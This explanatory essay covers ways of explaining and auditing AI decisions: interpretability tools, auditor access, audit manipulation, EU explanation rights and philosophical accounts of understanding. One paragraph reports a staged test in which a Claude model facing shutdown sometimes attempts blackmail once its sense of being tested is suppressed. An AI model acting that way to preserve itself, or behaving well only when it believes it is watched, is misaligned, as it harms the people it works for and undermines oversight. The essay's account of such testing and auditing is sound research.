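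One simple safeguard is to ask the oracle the same question ten times and keep the answer only if at least eight replies agree. On the secret-word task, this raised accuracy from 46.6 to 94.3 per cent, but only 19.4 per cent of the items passed. Out of 1,000 questions, the filter would keep 194 answers, about 183 of them correct, and discard about 283 other correct answers. As with LIME's lists of symptoms, agreement does not guarantee truth, because an oracle with a consistent bias can make the same mistake ten times.

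*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines blind spots for particular concepts and points out that a concept can be present in the activations without the oracle mentioning it, so an answer that omits a concept does not prove the concept is absent. Outsiders may also have trouble checking the method. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports that its researchers could not reproduce LatentQA from the published code and trained model.

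A newer design, the *natural language autoencoder*, does not need an answer key. One model turns an activation into a text description, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from that text. In Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, an explanation counts as good if the reconstruction is accurate, and training improves the descriptions by that standard. This sensibly tests whether the text carries information about the activation, but it does not check each sentence, so a false detail could remain if it barely affects the reconstruction. It also cannot show whether the first model used the information.

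### Tracing and altering the internals

Researchers can find out what a model used by following its computation and interfering with it, though this requires white-box access and a lot of skilled work. *Circuit Tracing* describes the method behind the study of 36 + 59. Researchers replace parts of a language model with more readable components trained to imitate them, then put in a prompt and get a graph of the steps from the prompt to the output.

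The graph describes the replacement model, which may reach the same answer as the original in a different way, as a decision tree trained to copy a lender's network might. Researchers therefore test a graph by altering the matching features in the original model and checking whether its output changes as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Partial results are probably to be expected, given how much computation it takes to find circuits with guarantees.

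Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a simpler tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activation affects the model's final layer, at that token and later ones, and averaged this over a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

Multiplying an activation by J and applying the model's usual last step gives every token a score. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce now or later. For the prompt about the animal that spins webs, "spider" scored highly in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

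This alone doesn't show that the model used the concept to reach "8". So the researchers swapped the part of the activation that stands for "spider" with the part for "ant", and left the rest alone. The model then answered "6". Across 50 prompts of this kind, a swap made the expected new answer the model's first choice in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

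Swapping the animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model works out the animal first and then uses it to find the number of legs. If the "spider" part already contained some "8", so that swapping the animals simply pasted in a new answer, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

The 70 per cent is a success rate for swaps, not the share of the model's behaviour that the researchers have explained. The concepts the lens picks out account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues found that this small part matters far more than its size suggests for answers that need an unspoken intermediate step, but much of the model's other processing falls outside it.

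### Information that a model holds but does not use

Another of their experiments shows why reading a concept in the activations is not enough. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish, then replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model while it read the question.

| Task | Normal output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
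| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether an inserted French sentence changes the language | Yes | Yes |

The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens during all four tasks, and the pattern was much the same across eight passages. An oracle that reported "the model is representing Spanish" while the model continued the passage would have been right about the activation. But the report would have been wrong, or at least incomplete, as an explanation of why the next sentence came out in Spanish, because changing that representation made no difference, which only the intervention could show.

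A similar experiment may help explain why a model's own account goes wrong. The researchers had the model continue a passage with lines of roughly equal width, and it broke the lines in about the right place. No numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked for the character count, numbers did appear, the model answered "46", and the same swap changed the answer to "65". The question put the count into a form the model could report. Its answer could therefore be correct about the passage without describing the state that produced the line break.

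Written reasoning sometimes passes such tests. When the researchers suppressed the most active lens concepts, Sonnet 4.5 kept much more of its ability to solve school maths problems if it wrote out the steps than if it answered directly. They interpret this to mean that the model used the text for work it would otherwise have to do internally, which suggests that its answers in these cases depended on the written steps.

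The researchers also tested whether a reason the model gave affected its behaviour. In a staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71 per cent of them it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. The researchers then removed the parts of its activations associated with words such as "fake" and "fictional". After that, the model mentioned a test in only 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Recognising the test was therefore one cause of its good behaviour, but not the only one, because the model still refused in most runs, often saying that blackmail is wrong.

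An intervention can show that a concept made a difference, but a failed intervention doesn't show that the concept played no part. The model may represent the concept in a form that the tool misses, or by several routes at once. The Jacobian lens gives only single tokens, so "prompt injection", the name for instructions hidden in the material a model reads, appears as two separate words. The lens also doesn't show how concepts are related, so a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show what has eight of what. The researchers can't make sense of some lists. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that every plan a model carries out must show up in the lens.

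Anthropic's researchers ran these experiments on Claude. Outsiders can try the lens on models with public parameters, but they cannot repeat the work on Claude without the company's help. A customer who wants to know why Claude refused a request usually has only the text Claude writes.

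## What must be disclosed to auditors and to people affected

Someone refused a loan, like a customer of Claude, usually has only what the company writes to her. Auditors usually get more, but they still depend on what the system's owner hands over. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) doubt that disclosing more is enough. They question the common assumption that people who can see a system can know how it works and govern it.

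*Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) notes that Ananny and Crawford also reject the assumptions that a system stays the same while people observe it and that observers have power over the system rather than the reverse. For example, an applicant who studies a lender's published model may be reading about a version the lender has already replaced. Even if she finds a mistake, she may have no way to make the lender reconsider.

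Disclosure can also hide information. Murray-Rust and colleagues note that an organisation can release so much material that nobody can find what they need. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) warns that organisations can use transparency to shift burdens onto users, which is hardest on people without technical training. Ananny and Crawford prefer to look *across* a system, at the people and organisations it connects, rather than only inside it. In the lender's case, this means asking who supplies the credit histories, who chose the pass mark and who hears appeals.

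Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, also thinks people pay too much attention to a system's inner workings, but he is more optimistic about what they can know. He argues that no system is wholly inscrutable, and that systems are opaque to outsiders mainly because of choices their controllers make. People can examine a system's design and purpose by asking who set its requirements, which alternatives they rejected and how they know the finished system meets the requirements. They can also examine its inputs, outputs and effects. The news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS in this way and found that it wrongly rated Black arrestees as at high risk of reoffending nearly twice as often as white arrestees.

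Kroll shows that we can always learn something about a system, but not that every relevant question has an answer. He calls it malpractice to deploy a system without understanding it adequately, and concedes that poorly documented development is remarkably common. If nobody recorded why a lender chose a pass mark of 60, blaming the lender will not recover the reason. An engineer can also know exactly what a credit-scoring network is for without knowing what in an applicant's spending pattern lowered her score.

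### What each kind of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds two categories to black-box and white-box access. *Grey-box* access lets auditors see some of the system's internals, such as the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next words. *Outside-the-box* access gives them information about the system's development and use, including code, training data, documentation and internal test results. The table applies these categories to questions an auditor might ask.

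| Question | Access needed | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Does changing only the applicant's sex change the decision? | Black-box | Whether it would for applications nobody tested |
| Does a filter hide harmful answers that the model still produces? | White-box, to study the model and filter separately | How often users get past the filter |
| Could a little further training restore an ability the developer tried to remove? | White-box, including permission to train the model | Whether a different kind of training would succeed |
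| Did the training data include illegal images? | The training data | How those images affected the model |
| Did the developer know about this fault? | Internal test reports and records of decisions | Anything nobody wrote down |
| What happened in this applicant's case? | Logs and the version of the model used that day | Whether the rule it followed was fair |

Black-box tests can reveal a failure, but no finite number of them can rule out failures without further assumptions. Casper and colleagues discuss an auditor who wants to know whether a language model panders to users' political views. With black-box access, the auditor can only compare sample conversations, but white-box access would let them train a classifier to predict from the model's activations whether a user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier failed, that would be stronger evidence than sample conversations that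 the model does not adapt its answers to the user's politics.

A classifier's failure would not rule out pandering, because a better classifier might succeed. Even a successful classifier would not prove pandering, because a model can represent something without using it, as Claude did when it continued the Spanish passage.

Auditors need to test the system itself, even when they have documents about it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that they need at least black-box access, because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system being audited. A document may instead describe an earlier version or what the developers intended to build. Tests and documents work best together, since auditors can use reports of internal tests to decide what to examine.

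Companies worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses remotely without being able to copy the parameters, or having them work in a secure room on the company's premises. They compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 experts to inspect nuclear facilities on site. They also note that a developer's own employees may be more likely than auditors to take knowledge to a competitor, because competitors try to recruit them.

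In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for evaluators from outside organisations to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Later that month, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that provides for an external auditor, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

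How much embedded evaluators can learn will depend on what they may inspect, whom they may question and what they may publish. Those who work on site but can only submit prompts still have only black-box access. Casper and colleagues recommend that anyone reporting an audit disclose what access the auditors had and what methods they used, which would apply to embedded evaluators too.

### Passing an audit without fixing the system

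A company that recognises an auditor's test cases can answer them differently from real ones. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) analyses this for a common fairness test, which compares the approval rates of two groups. The number of answers the company needs to change grows with the size of the smaller group, so an unbalanced test set makes cheating easier.

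Suppose an auditor sends a lender 1,000 applications, 900 from men and 100 from women, and allows their approval rates to differ by up to 10 percentage points. The lender's model approves 70 per cent of the men and 50 per cent of the women. The lender can pass by changing just ten of the women's refusals to approvals, 1 per cent of its answers.

The auditor can defend against this by including applications for which the true decision is already known, perhaps because real applicants have shared their letters. Suppose the lender cannot recognise these checks. If the auditor spreads 50 of them at random over the test set, the chance of catching at least one altered answer is about 40 per cent. With 300 checks, it is over 95 per cent. If all 50 checks are among the women's applications, where the lender made its changes, the chance is over 99 per cent.

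*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) argues that auditors cannot tell whether someone has altered the answers without some prior knowledge of what those answers are likely to be. It also notes that a company can cheat more easily if it sees all the questions before answering any.

Another trick is to change the model itself. Models with nearly the same accuracy can disagree about individual people, and *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to exploit this. In one, *hard manipulation*, a company trains a model normally and then edits its parameters to reverse a particular person's result, leaving other people's results almost or entirely unchanged. Black-box tests will not expose the edit, because the edited model answers every query consistently. An auditor with the training data and code can detect it by using them to recover the original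 model.

In *soft manipulation*, the company trains many plausible models and keeps one that gives the result it wants. Training data and code do not expose this, because an auditor who reruns the code gets the same model the company presented. The auditor would also need to see the discarded models, or a plan, written in advance, for choosing among them. Chou and colleagues reviewed more than fifty laws, standards and guidance documents. Every setting they covered required some documentation, but none required such a plan.

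Soft manipulation is also hard to distinguish from ordinary work, because developers routinely train many models and keep one. Even a plan written in advance suits a single court case better than a product that its developers keep updating. Chou and colleagues recommend that companies keep dated versions of their products, so that reviewers can judge a disputed decision against the model that made it. This would also stop a company from producing a convenient new model after someone complains.

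### A false reason that one customer cannot expose

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares an online service to a bouncer at a club. A bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour will give some other reason. An online service can do the same automatically. It makes its decision using a forbidden characteristic, then constructs a second model that ignores the characteristic but gives the same decision for this customer, and explains the second model instead.

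In one example, a club admits everyone under 60 but turns away older people who are in disguise. It refuses a 62-year-old woman in disguise. To explain the refusal, the club deletes the age test from its decision tree, which leaves a rule against disguises. She knows that she is in disguise and that the club refused her, so the explanation fits everything she knows.

Such a second model always exists. Le Merrer and Trédan show that, for any one customer, exactly half of the yes-or-no rules that ignore the forbidden characteristic give the required decision. Many of those rules would sound absurd, but pruning a decision tree gives one that sounds reasonable. A customer who receives only one explanation therefore cannot rule out that the service invented it.

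A second customer can reveal the lie. If a 49-year-old gets in wearing the same disguise, the disguise cannot be the whole reason the first customer was refused. Le Merrer and Trédan call two customers an *incoherent pair* if they match on every permitted characteristic but get different decisions. Every service that uses a forbidden characteristic to decide at least one case has such a pair, but it may be hard to find.

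To estimate how hard this is, they trained 30 small neural networks on records of 1,000 German bank customers. They then took test profiles and replaced four characteristics (employment, sex and status, age, and whether the person was a foreigner) with those of other customers. Changing all four altered the decision in 4.25 per cent of cases, but changing only sex and status altered it in 0.27 per cent. They report that a user would need to test 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to be 99 per cent confident of finding one where the decisions differ. Their averages seem to imply fewer, about 107 and 1,700 if the tests are independent, but one customer could hardly manage even that. The service could also block anyone who sends too many queries.

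Finding no two people who fit the same explanation but got different decisions does not prove that the service is honest. The test also works only if an explanation states a complete rule, so that everyone who meets its conditions gets the same decision. A lender that says "your debts were the main factor" has not promised to refuse everyone with the same debts, so its explanation could still be true if it lends to someone who owes just as much. This makes vague reasons safer than precise ones for a dishonest company. A regulator who wants people to be able to check explanations should require companies to say what else had to be true for the decision to follow.

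Customers have a better chance if they work together. Associations that test for discrimination send out people who differ in only one respect and compare how a business treats them. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, could not easily share information about the people who hired them. Murray-Rust and colleagues describe how a separate website, Turkopticon, let them report bad employers to one another. Refused applicants could also look for incoherent pairs together if enough of them were willing to share personal details. An auditor with white-box access to the system the club actually uses could look for the age test directly.

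### An index of what companies publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) presents the third edition of an index that scores companies developing large general-purpose AI models. This edition scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, which cover what goes into a model, the model itself and what happens after its release. For one indicator, for example, a company has to name its five largest sources for a given kind of training data. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves, and the Index team compiled reports on the other six from information it gathered (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025).

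The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that xAI and Midjourney share no information about the data used to build their models, the risks or the steps they take to reduce those risks. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba scored in the middle, averaging 36. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its model, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a good result is due to test answers being in the training data.

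The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. The fall since 2024 is partly due to changes in the Index, which replaced or revised many indicators, made several harder to satisfy and added four companies. The clearest evidence of a decline is that some companies stopped publishing information they had published before. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computation, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

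The Index measures disclosure by awarding points for information that companies make public. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which introduced it, states that it concerns developers' practices "as measured by the information they share regarding their models". IBM's score of 95 therefore does not mean that anyone can explain a particular answer from an IBM model. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30, although they had published the parameters of the models the Index scored. Researchers can examine those models in ways they cannot examine a closed model with a higher score.

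Scoring companies on disclosure is still useful because outsiders cannot study records they do not know exist. But a company that wants a high score could concentrate on whatever earns points with the least effort. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) acknowledges that companies may game the Index and that scoring each indicator as either met or unmet is a limitation.

### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

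People affected by a decision need less information than auditors, but it has to be about their own case. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on what information they can demand under the GDPR. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating firm, found her creditworthiness insufficient.

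The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. An Austrian court found that the firm had not given her this information, or at least had not properly justified withholding it. When she tried to enforce that judgment, a court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what exactly the firm had to tell her.

The Court of Justice held that the firm must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result, so that she could understand which data it used and how. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be enough. The Court suggested that the firm could tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. It reasoned that people need to understand an automated decision before they can effectively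 challenge it.

A small lender refuses an applicant because she scored 49 and needed 60. A letter that gave only the formula would leave her to do the arithmetic. A better letter would list the income, repayments and years of employment the lender used, and explain that she would have got the loan if her repayments had been about 367 euros lower. She could then notice if a clerk had typed the wrong number of years.

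Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court held that a company that makes this objection must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied people access whenever disclosure would endanger a trade secret.

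This arrangement also offers some protection against invented reasons. The customer cannot check whether the firm applied the principles it describes, but an authority with access to the code and records may be able to. The authority needs enough skilled staff to do this, and in most cases nobody will ask it to check.

The ruling largely settles whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation, but only for decisions that count as automated. In an earlier case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court held that producing a score can count as an automated decision if another company relies on it heavily. A rating firm therefore cannot avoid the duty to explain merely because a phone company sends the refusal.

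The OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* calls for developers and operators to provide information that lets people challenge an output, but does not generally require them to disclose source code or data sets.

### Duties under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers more decisions, because it also applies when a person makes the final choice with the help of a high-risk AI system. High-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness and selecting job applicants. Two of its articles concern what outsiders can learn:

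- *Article 13* requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must supply instructions that cover, among other things, the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, and how to collect and interpret its logs.
- *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation from the organisation that made a decision about them using most kinds of high-risk system, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision itself.

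The second article depends on the first in practice. A recruiter cannot explain a tool's role to a rejected candidate without knowing, for example, whether a person or a program scored her answers. The list in the municipal recruitment case did not show this. People can also disagree about what Article 86 means by the "main elements" of a decision. Telling a candidate that she ranked 40th out of 200 might describe the decision correctly but give her nothing she could contest.

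These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for uses such as credit and hiring. An amending law known as the Omnibus has postponed the high-risk duties, including Article 13, to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in *The National Law Review*, reports that the law took effect in July 2026. The position of Article 86 is less clear because it belongs to a different chapter of the Act. But it applies only to high-risk systems, so it may be of little use before the rules for those systems take effect. Until then, people who want to know why a credit-rating firm gave them a poor rating will mostly have to rely on the GDPR.

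### Is there a moral right to an explanation?

Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* that institutions would owe people explanations even if no law required it, because people need explanations for what she calls *informed self-advocacy*. People subject to an institution's decisions need to be able to represent their interests to it and pursue their goals within its rules. They must know the rules so they can plan ahead, and how the institution applied them so they can hold it responsible for mistakes or unfair treatment. If a lender explains why it refused a loan, the borrower might reduce her repayments before applying again, or show that the lender had the wrong figures.

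Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, argues that an opaque system can undermine people's autonomy, their ability to shape their lives through deliberate choices, even if it makes no mistakes. Suppose everyone who wants a government job must fill in a questionnaire for a program called GOV-1, which is unbiased and selects candidates more reliably than any alternative. If nobody can find out what affects its decisions, people cannot sensibly decide what to study or what experience to get.

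On his account, a system is transparent to people to the extent that they can grasp the causes of its outcomes, meaning that they know how changing those causes would change the outcomes. They can know this without seeing the code, but they need the information before they apply. A right to an explanation after a refusal would come too late for someone who has spent three years on the wrong degree.

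Vaassen reports two objections to such a right. Alex John London compares opaque programs to medicines that work for unknown reasons, and Zerilli and colleagues argue that the right would set a double standard for programs and people. Vaassen replies that his argument requires no double standard. A hiring committee that never revealed what it looked for would threaten applicants' autonomy as much as a program that did the same, and neither would have to describe its inner mechanism.

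Kroll objects that explaining single decisions diverts attention from how a system treats whole groups, and does little about the unequal power between a company and an individual. He is right about groups, since a lender can give each refused woman a plausible reason and still treat women worse than men. But an audit of group averages would probably miss one applicant's mistyped employment record, so a system needs both audits and explanations. His point about power is harder to answer, because a borrower who learns of an error in her file gains little if no one has to correct it. A right to an explanation should therefore come with a right to contest the decision.

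In *Transparency is Surveillance*, the philosopher Nguyen worries that experts who must give reasons for their decisions may make up ones that the public will accept. Worse, they may start to act only on reasons that non-experts can understand, and so lose the benefit of their expertise. An experienced doctor who notices that a patient looks unwell might ignore this because it would be hard to defend in a report. Similarly, a lender might replace an accurate model with a less accurate one that is easier to explain, and then deny loans to some people who would have repaid them.

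This is a serious drawback when an expert's judgement is better than anything the expert can put into words. It matters less when an organisation can answer "what if" questions by rerunning a program, because the program can keep using patterns nobody has a name for. For example, a lender doesn't need to build a simpler model to tell an applicant that lower repayments would have changed the result.

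Answers of this kind may still teach people to manipulate the system. Kroll imagines a credit model that favours borrowers who wear expensive clothes, because clothes are correlated with income. If the lender disclosed this, applicants could buy or borrow a suit without becoming more likely to repay. Kroll would reject that model anyway, because good clothes do not make anyone creditworthy. If the model used applicants' monthly debt repayments instead, those who followed the lender's explanation would have to reduce their debts, which would make the loan safer for both sides.

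## Fitting explanations to what the audience can understand

When a lender refuses a loan, the applicant, the case officer who handles her file and the engineer who maintains the scoring program may all want to know why. The detail the engineer needs may mean nothing to the applicant, so a letter written for her will leave most of it out. European law requires firms to explain automated decisions intelligibly, but whoever writes the explanation still has to know what its reader can understand and what the reader will use it for.

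### What differs between readers

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) introduced the six roles that Zednik later used and described what people in each role want. In its lending example, developers want to improve the program, senior staff want to make good decisions, and an applicant wants to challenge a refusal or get a better risk score. These aims can conflict, since the lender may fear that an applicant who understands the program will game it. People whose past loan records were used to train the program may also want to know, for example, what would change if the lender deleted those records. A neural network would stay the same until someone retrained it, but a program that compares each applicant with stored records would change immediately.

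Roles are not always easy to assign. Tomsett and colleagues debated who makes the decision when a program recommends a treatment, since the doctor is responsible for the advice but the patient chooses whether to follow it. One person can also have several roles. For example, a defendant's lawyers become examiners if they appeal against a bail decision.

Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, argue that knowing someone's role, even when it is clear, is little help in judging what they can understand. Some schemes class both doctors and patients as "consumers" of a diagnostic model, though they need different explanations. Ranking people from novice to expert has similar problems, because someone can be an expert in one relevant field and a novice in another. A loan officer with thirty years' experience, for example, may know nothing about machine learning.

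Suresh and colleagues distinguish three kinds of knowledge. *Formal* knowledge is theory learned from textbooks and courses, *instrumental* knowledge is skill in applying that theory with tools, and *personal* knowledge comes from experience and includes a person's values. A person can have each kind of knowledge about machine learning, the field the data come from, and the wider setting. The table applies this scheme to lending.

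| | Formal | Instrumental | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | The mathematics of training | Using standard software to build a model | Knowing which settings tend to work |
| Lending | Credit law and theories of risk | Reading a credit report | Having granted loans, or been refused one |
| Wider setting | Research on redlining, the refusal to lend in certain neighbourhoods | Familiarity with other automated services | Living in a neighbourhood that lenders avoid |

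Knowledge from one field can help in another. Suresh and colleagues cite interviews with medical practitioners who asked for a primer on AI but already understood from other clinical technology that a model's output would sometimes be wrong. An explanation for them could build on what they know about the error rates of laboratory tests. Suresh and colleagues also used their scheme to describe the people in 58 papers on interpretability, which shows that the scheme is flexible, but not that it leads to better explanations.

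Two readers with the same knowledge can still need different explanations because they have different amounts of time and power. A case officer with ten minutes per file cannot use a forty-page report, even if she would understand every page. An applicant can reduce her repayments but cannot change the formula, so its coefficients matter to her mainly as a guide to what she should do. Needs also change with practice. In her first week, an officer has to learn what a score of 49 means, but after a thousand files she may only want to know what is unusual about the current one.

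A lender can't interview every applicant about what they know, but it can show a draft letter to a few similar people and ask what they would do next.

### The same refusal for three readers

The small lender from earlier approves anyone who scores at least 60 on this formula:

score = 20 + 0.02 × income − 0.03 × repayments + 2 × years in current job

The applicant earns 2,400 euros a month, repays 700 and has been in her job for one year, so she scores 49. Here is the refusal in three versions.

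The explanation for the engineer is "Version 3 of the formula has a pass mark of 60. The inputs were an income of 2,400, repayments of 700 and 1 year in the job. The score was 20 + 48 − 21 + 2 = 49. No input was missing or out of range."

This is enough to check the calculation, but it omits where the three figures came from, why the pass mark is 60 and whether the formula treats people fairly. An engineer who only wants to know whether the program worked doesn't need any of that.

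The case officer could be told, "The applicant scored 49 and needs 60. She earned only 2 points for time in her job. The formula does not include savings or whether her job is permanent. Before you confirm the refusal, check her start date and repayments against her documents."

This version omits most of the arithmetic, which the officer can look up. It also omits how often people who score 49 repay their loans, which is a serious gap if she can overrule the formula.

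The lender could tell the applicant, "We refused your application because you scored 49 points and needed 60. We used a monthly income of 2,400 euros, monthly repayments of 700 euros and one year in your current job. If your repayments had been 333 euros and the other figures the same, we would have approved the loan. If any of these figures is wrong, you can call us, and a member of staff will correct it and score your application again."

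The applicant doesn't get the formula or learn that an extra 550 euros of income would also have been enough. She also isn't told that the repayment target may change, and this omission could cost her money. If she waits a year before applying again, she will have two more points for her time in the job, and repayments of 400 euros will be low enough. If the lender raises the pass mark to 65 in the meantime, she could reduce her repayments to 333 euros and still be refused. Adding a sentence about possible changes to the target would prevent this mistake.

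The versions leave out different details, but they don't contradict one another. An auditor can therefore compare them and check that the figures in the applicant's letter match the engineer's.

### Making understanding the aim

In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the philosopher Andrés Páez argued that people who design explanations have no clear goal until they know what it means to understand a model. In his 2026 chapter *Axe the X in XAI*, he suggests replacing the term "explainable AI" with "understandable AI."

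The chapter is a reply to Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, who hold that a neural network's outputs can be explained in the same way as any natural event, however complex the network is. On Carl Hempel's classic account, scientists explain an event by deducing it from general laws and particular facts, all of which must be true. Erasmus and his co-authors treat a network's weights as the laws and an image's input values as the facts, and from these they deduce the label the network gives the image.

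Páez replies that the weights are a long list of facts about one custom-made tool, not general laws, and that the list does not show how the features of an image relate to its label. He also claims that nobody can verify the list, because many parameter settings would make equivalent networks. That claim seems wrong for anyone with white-box access. Training might have produced other parameters that work equally well, but the engineers can still read the ones stored in their files.

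He proposes that someone understands a system to the extent that they can use what they know about it, for example to predict what it would do with different inputs, to repair it, or even to game it. Beisbart applied a similar test to climate modellers, who knew why sea level rose in their simulation but could not say what would have made it rise less. A practical advantage of defining understanding this way is that researchers can give a reader a new case and see how they handle it, rather than guess what is in the reader's head.

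Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, keep the word "explanation" but tie it to the same kind of ability. They call something explainable to an audience to the extent that an explainer can give that audience the information it needs to draw the inferences that serve the purposes at issue in the conversation. In their example, Mo says he understands his fridge because he can keep food fresh in it. When it breaks, he says he doesn't understand it. He knows as much about the fridge as before, but the purpose is now to repair it.

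They list five obstacles to drawing those inferences. Secrecy, lack of technical knowledge and complexity resemble Burrell's three sources of opacity. The other two can make an explanation fail even when the model is simple and the readers are well trained. Suppose a program predicts traffic jams at a junction from camera images, and its rule treats activity in a certain group of pixels as a sign that a jam is more likely.

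- If the pixels are scattered over several cameras, they match nothing that people have a concept for. Nyrup and Robinson call this a failure of *semantic mapping*.
- If the pixels show a car park across town, everyone recognises a car park, but they may lack the *domain knowledge* to see how it could affect the junction.
- If the pixels show the turn-off to a main road that leads to the junction, people can follow the rule. They can also foresee that roadworks on that road might make the predictions unreliable.

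Nyrup and Robinson apply their account to a model from a military hospital in Beijing. The model predicts whether patients with disorders of consciousness after a brain injury will recover within a year, and was 88 per cent accurate on patients not in its training data. It is a linear function of nine inputs, such as the patient's age and measures of brain activity that neuroscientists already use. Its developers called it interpretable, and Nyrup and Robinson agree that it is highly explainable to researchers who want to compare it with earlier studies.

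The model may be much less explainable to a family deciding about life support. They know what age is, but probably not what a connection between two brain networks implies. The test data included eight patients who regained consciousness although doctors had scored them below the legal threshold for withdrawing life support. The model predicted recovery for seven of them but missed the eighth. The family would need to know about that error, and they couldn't learn about it from an explanation of the model's nine inputs.

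Professionals may also want something other than the reason for an output. Nyrup and Robinson describe a hospital program that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The clinicians wanted to know what data the program used, how its developers had validated it and which decisions it was meant to support. They were not interested in what had caused the sepsis, because the treatment was the same whatever the cause. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting Explainable AI In Context*, call this an *institutional explanation*. It sets out why a system is reliable and suited to its task and setting. They think doctors need it to justify relying on an opaque system, whereas many post-hoc explanations are more useful to engineers.

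Starting from the purposes at issue lets us argue about what the audience *should* be able to do, as well as what it wants. But someone has to set those purposes. If a lender decided that its letters should keep applicants calm, a soothing letter might count as a good explanation on this account. Nyrup and Robinson do not think their definition can rule this out, and say that people should argue about the purpose directly. The applicant's right to contest the refusal gives her a purpose that the lender cannot choose for her.

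### When a simplification misleads

Every explanation of a complicated model leaves something out, and many are strictly false. Páez quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original. Páez accepts this but thinks a simple stand-in, such as a small decision tree that imitates a network, can be "true enough", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Catherine Elgin.

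Will Fleisher defends a similar view in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022). Critics say post-hoc explanations are mere rationalisations, because the system that produces them works quite differently from the system they explain. Fleisher replies that scientists also learn from models that misrepresent their subject. The ideal gas law, for instance, falsely treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, but it still helps people understand why heating a sealed can raises the pressure inside.

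Physicists, however, know which falsehoods the law contains and roughly where they start to matter, such as at very high pressure. Someone who receives a simplified account of a lender's network usually knows neither. Suppose the network refuses 1,000 out of 10,000 applicants, and a decision tree agrees with it in 95 per cent of all cases. If the 500 disagreements are all about applicants the network refused, the tree would have approved half of the people whose refusals it is supposed to explain. The lender should therefore report how often the tree agrees with the network about refused applicants. Even when the two agree, the tree may reach its decision for a different reason.

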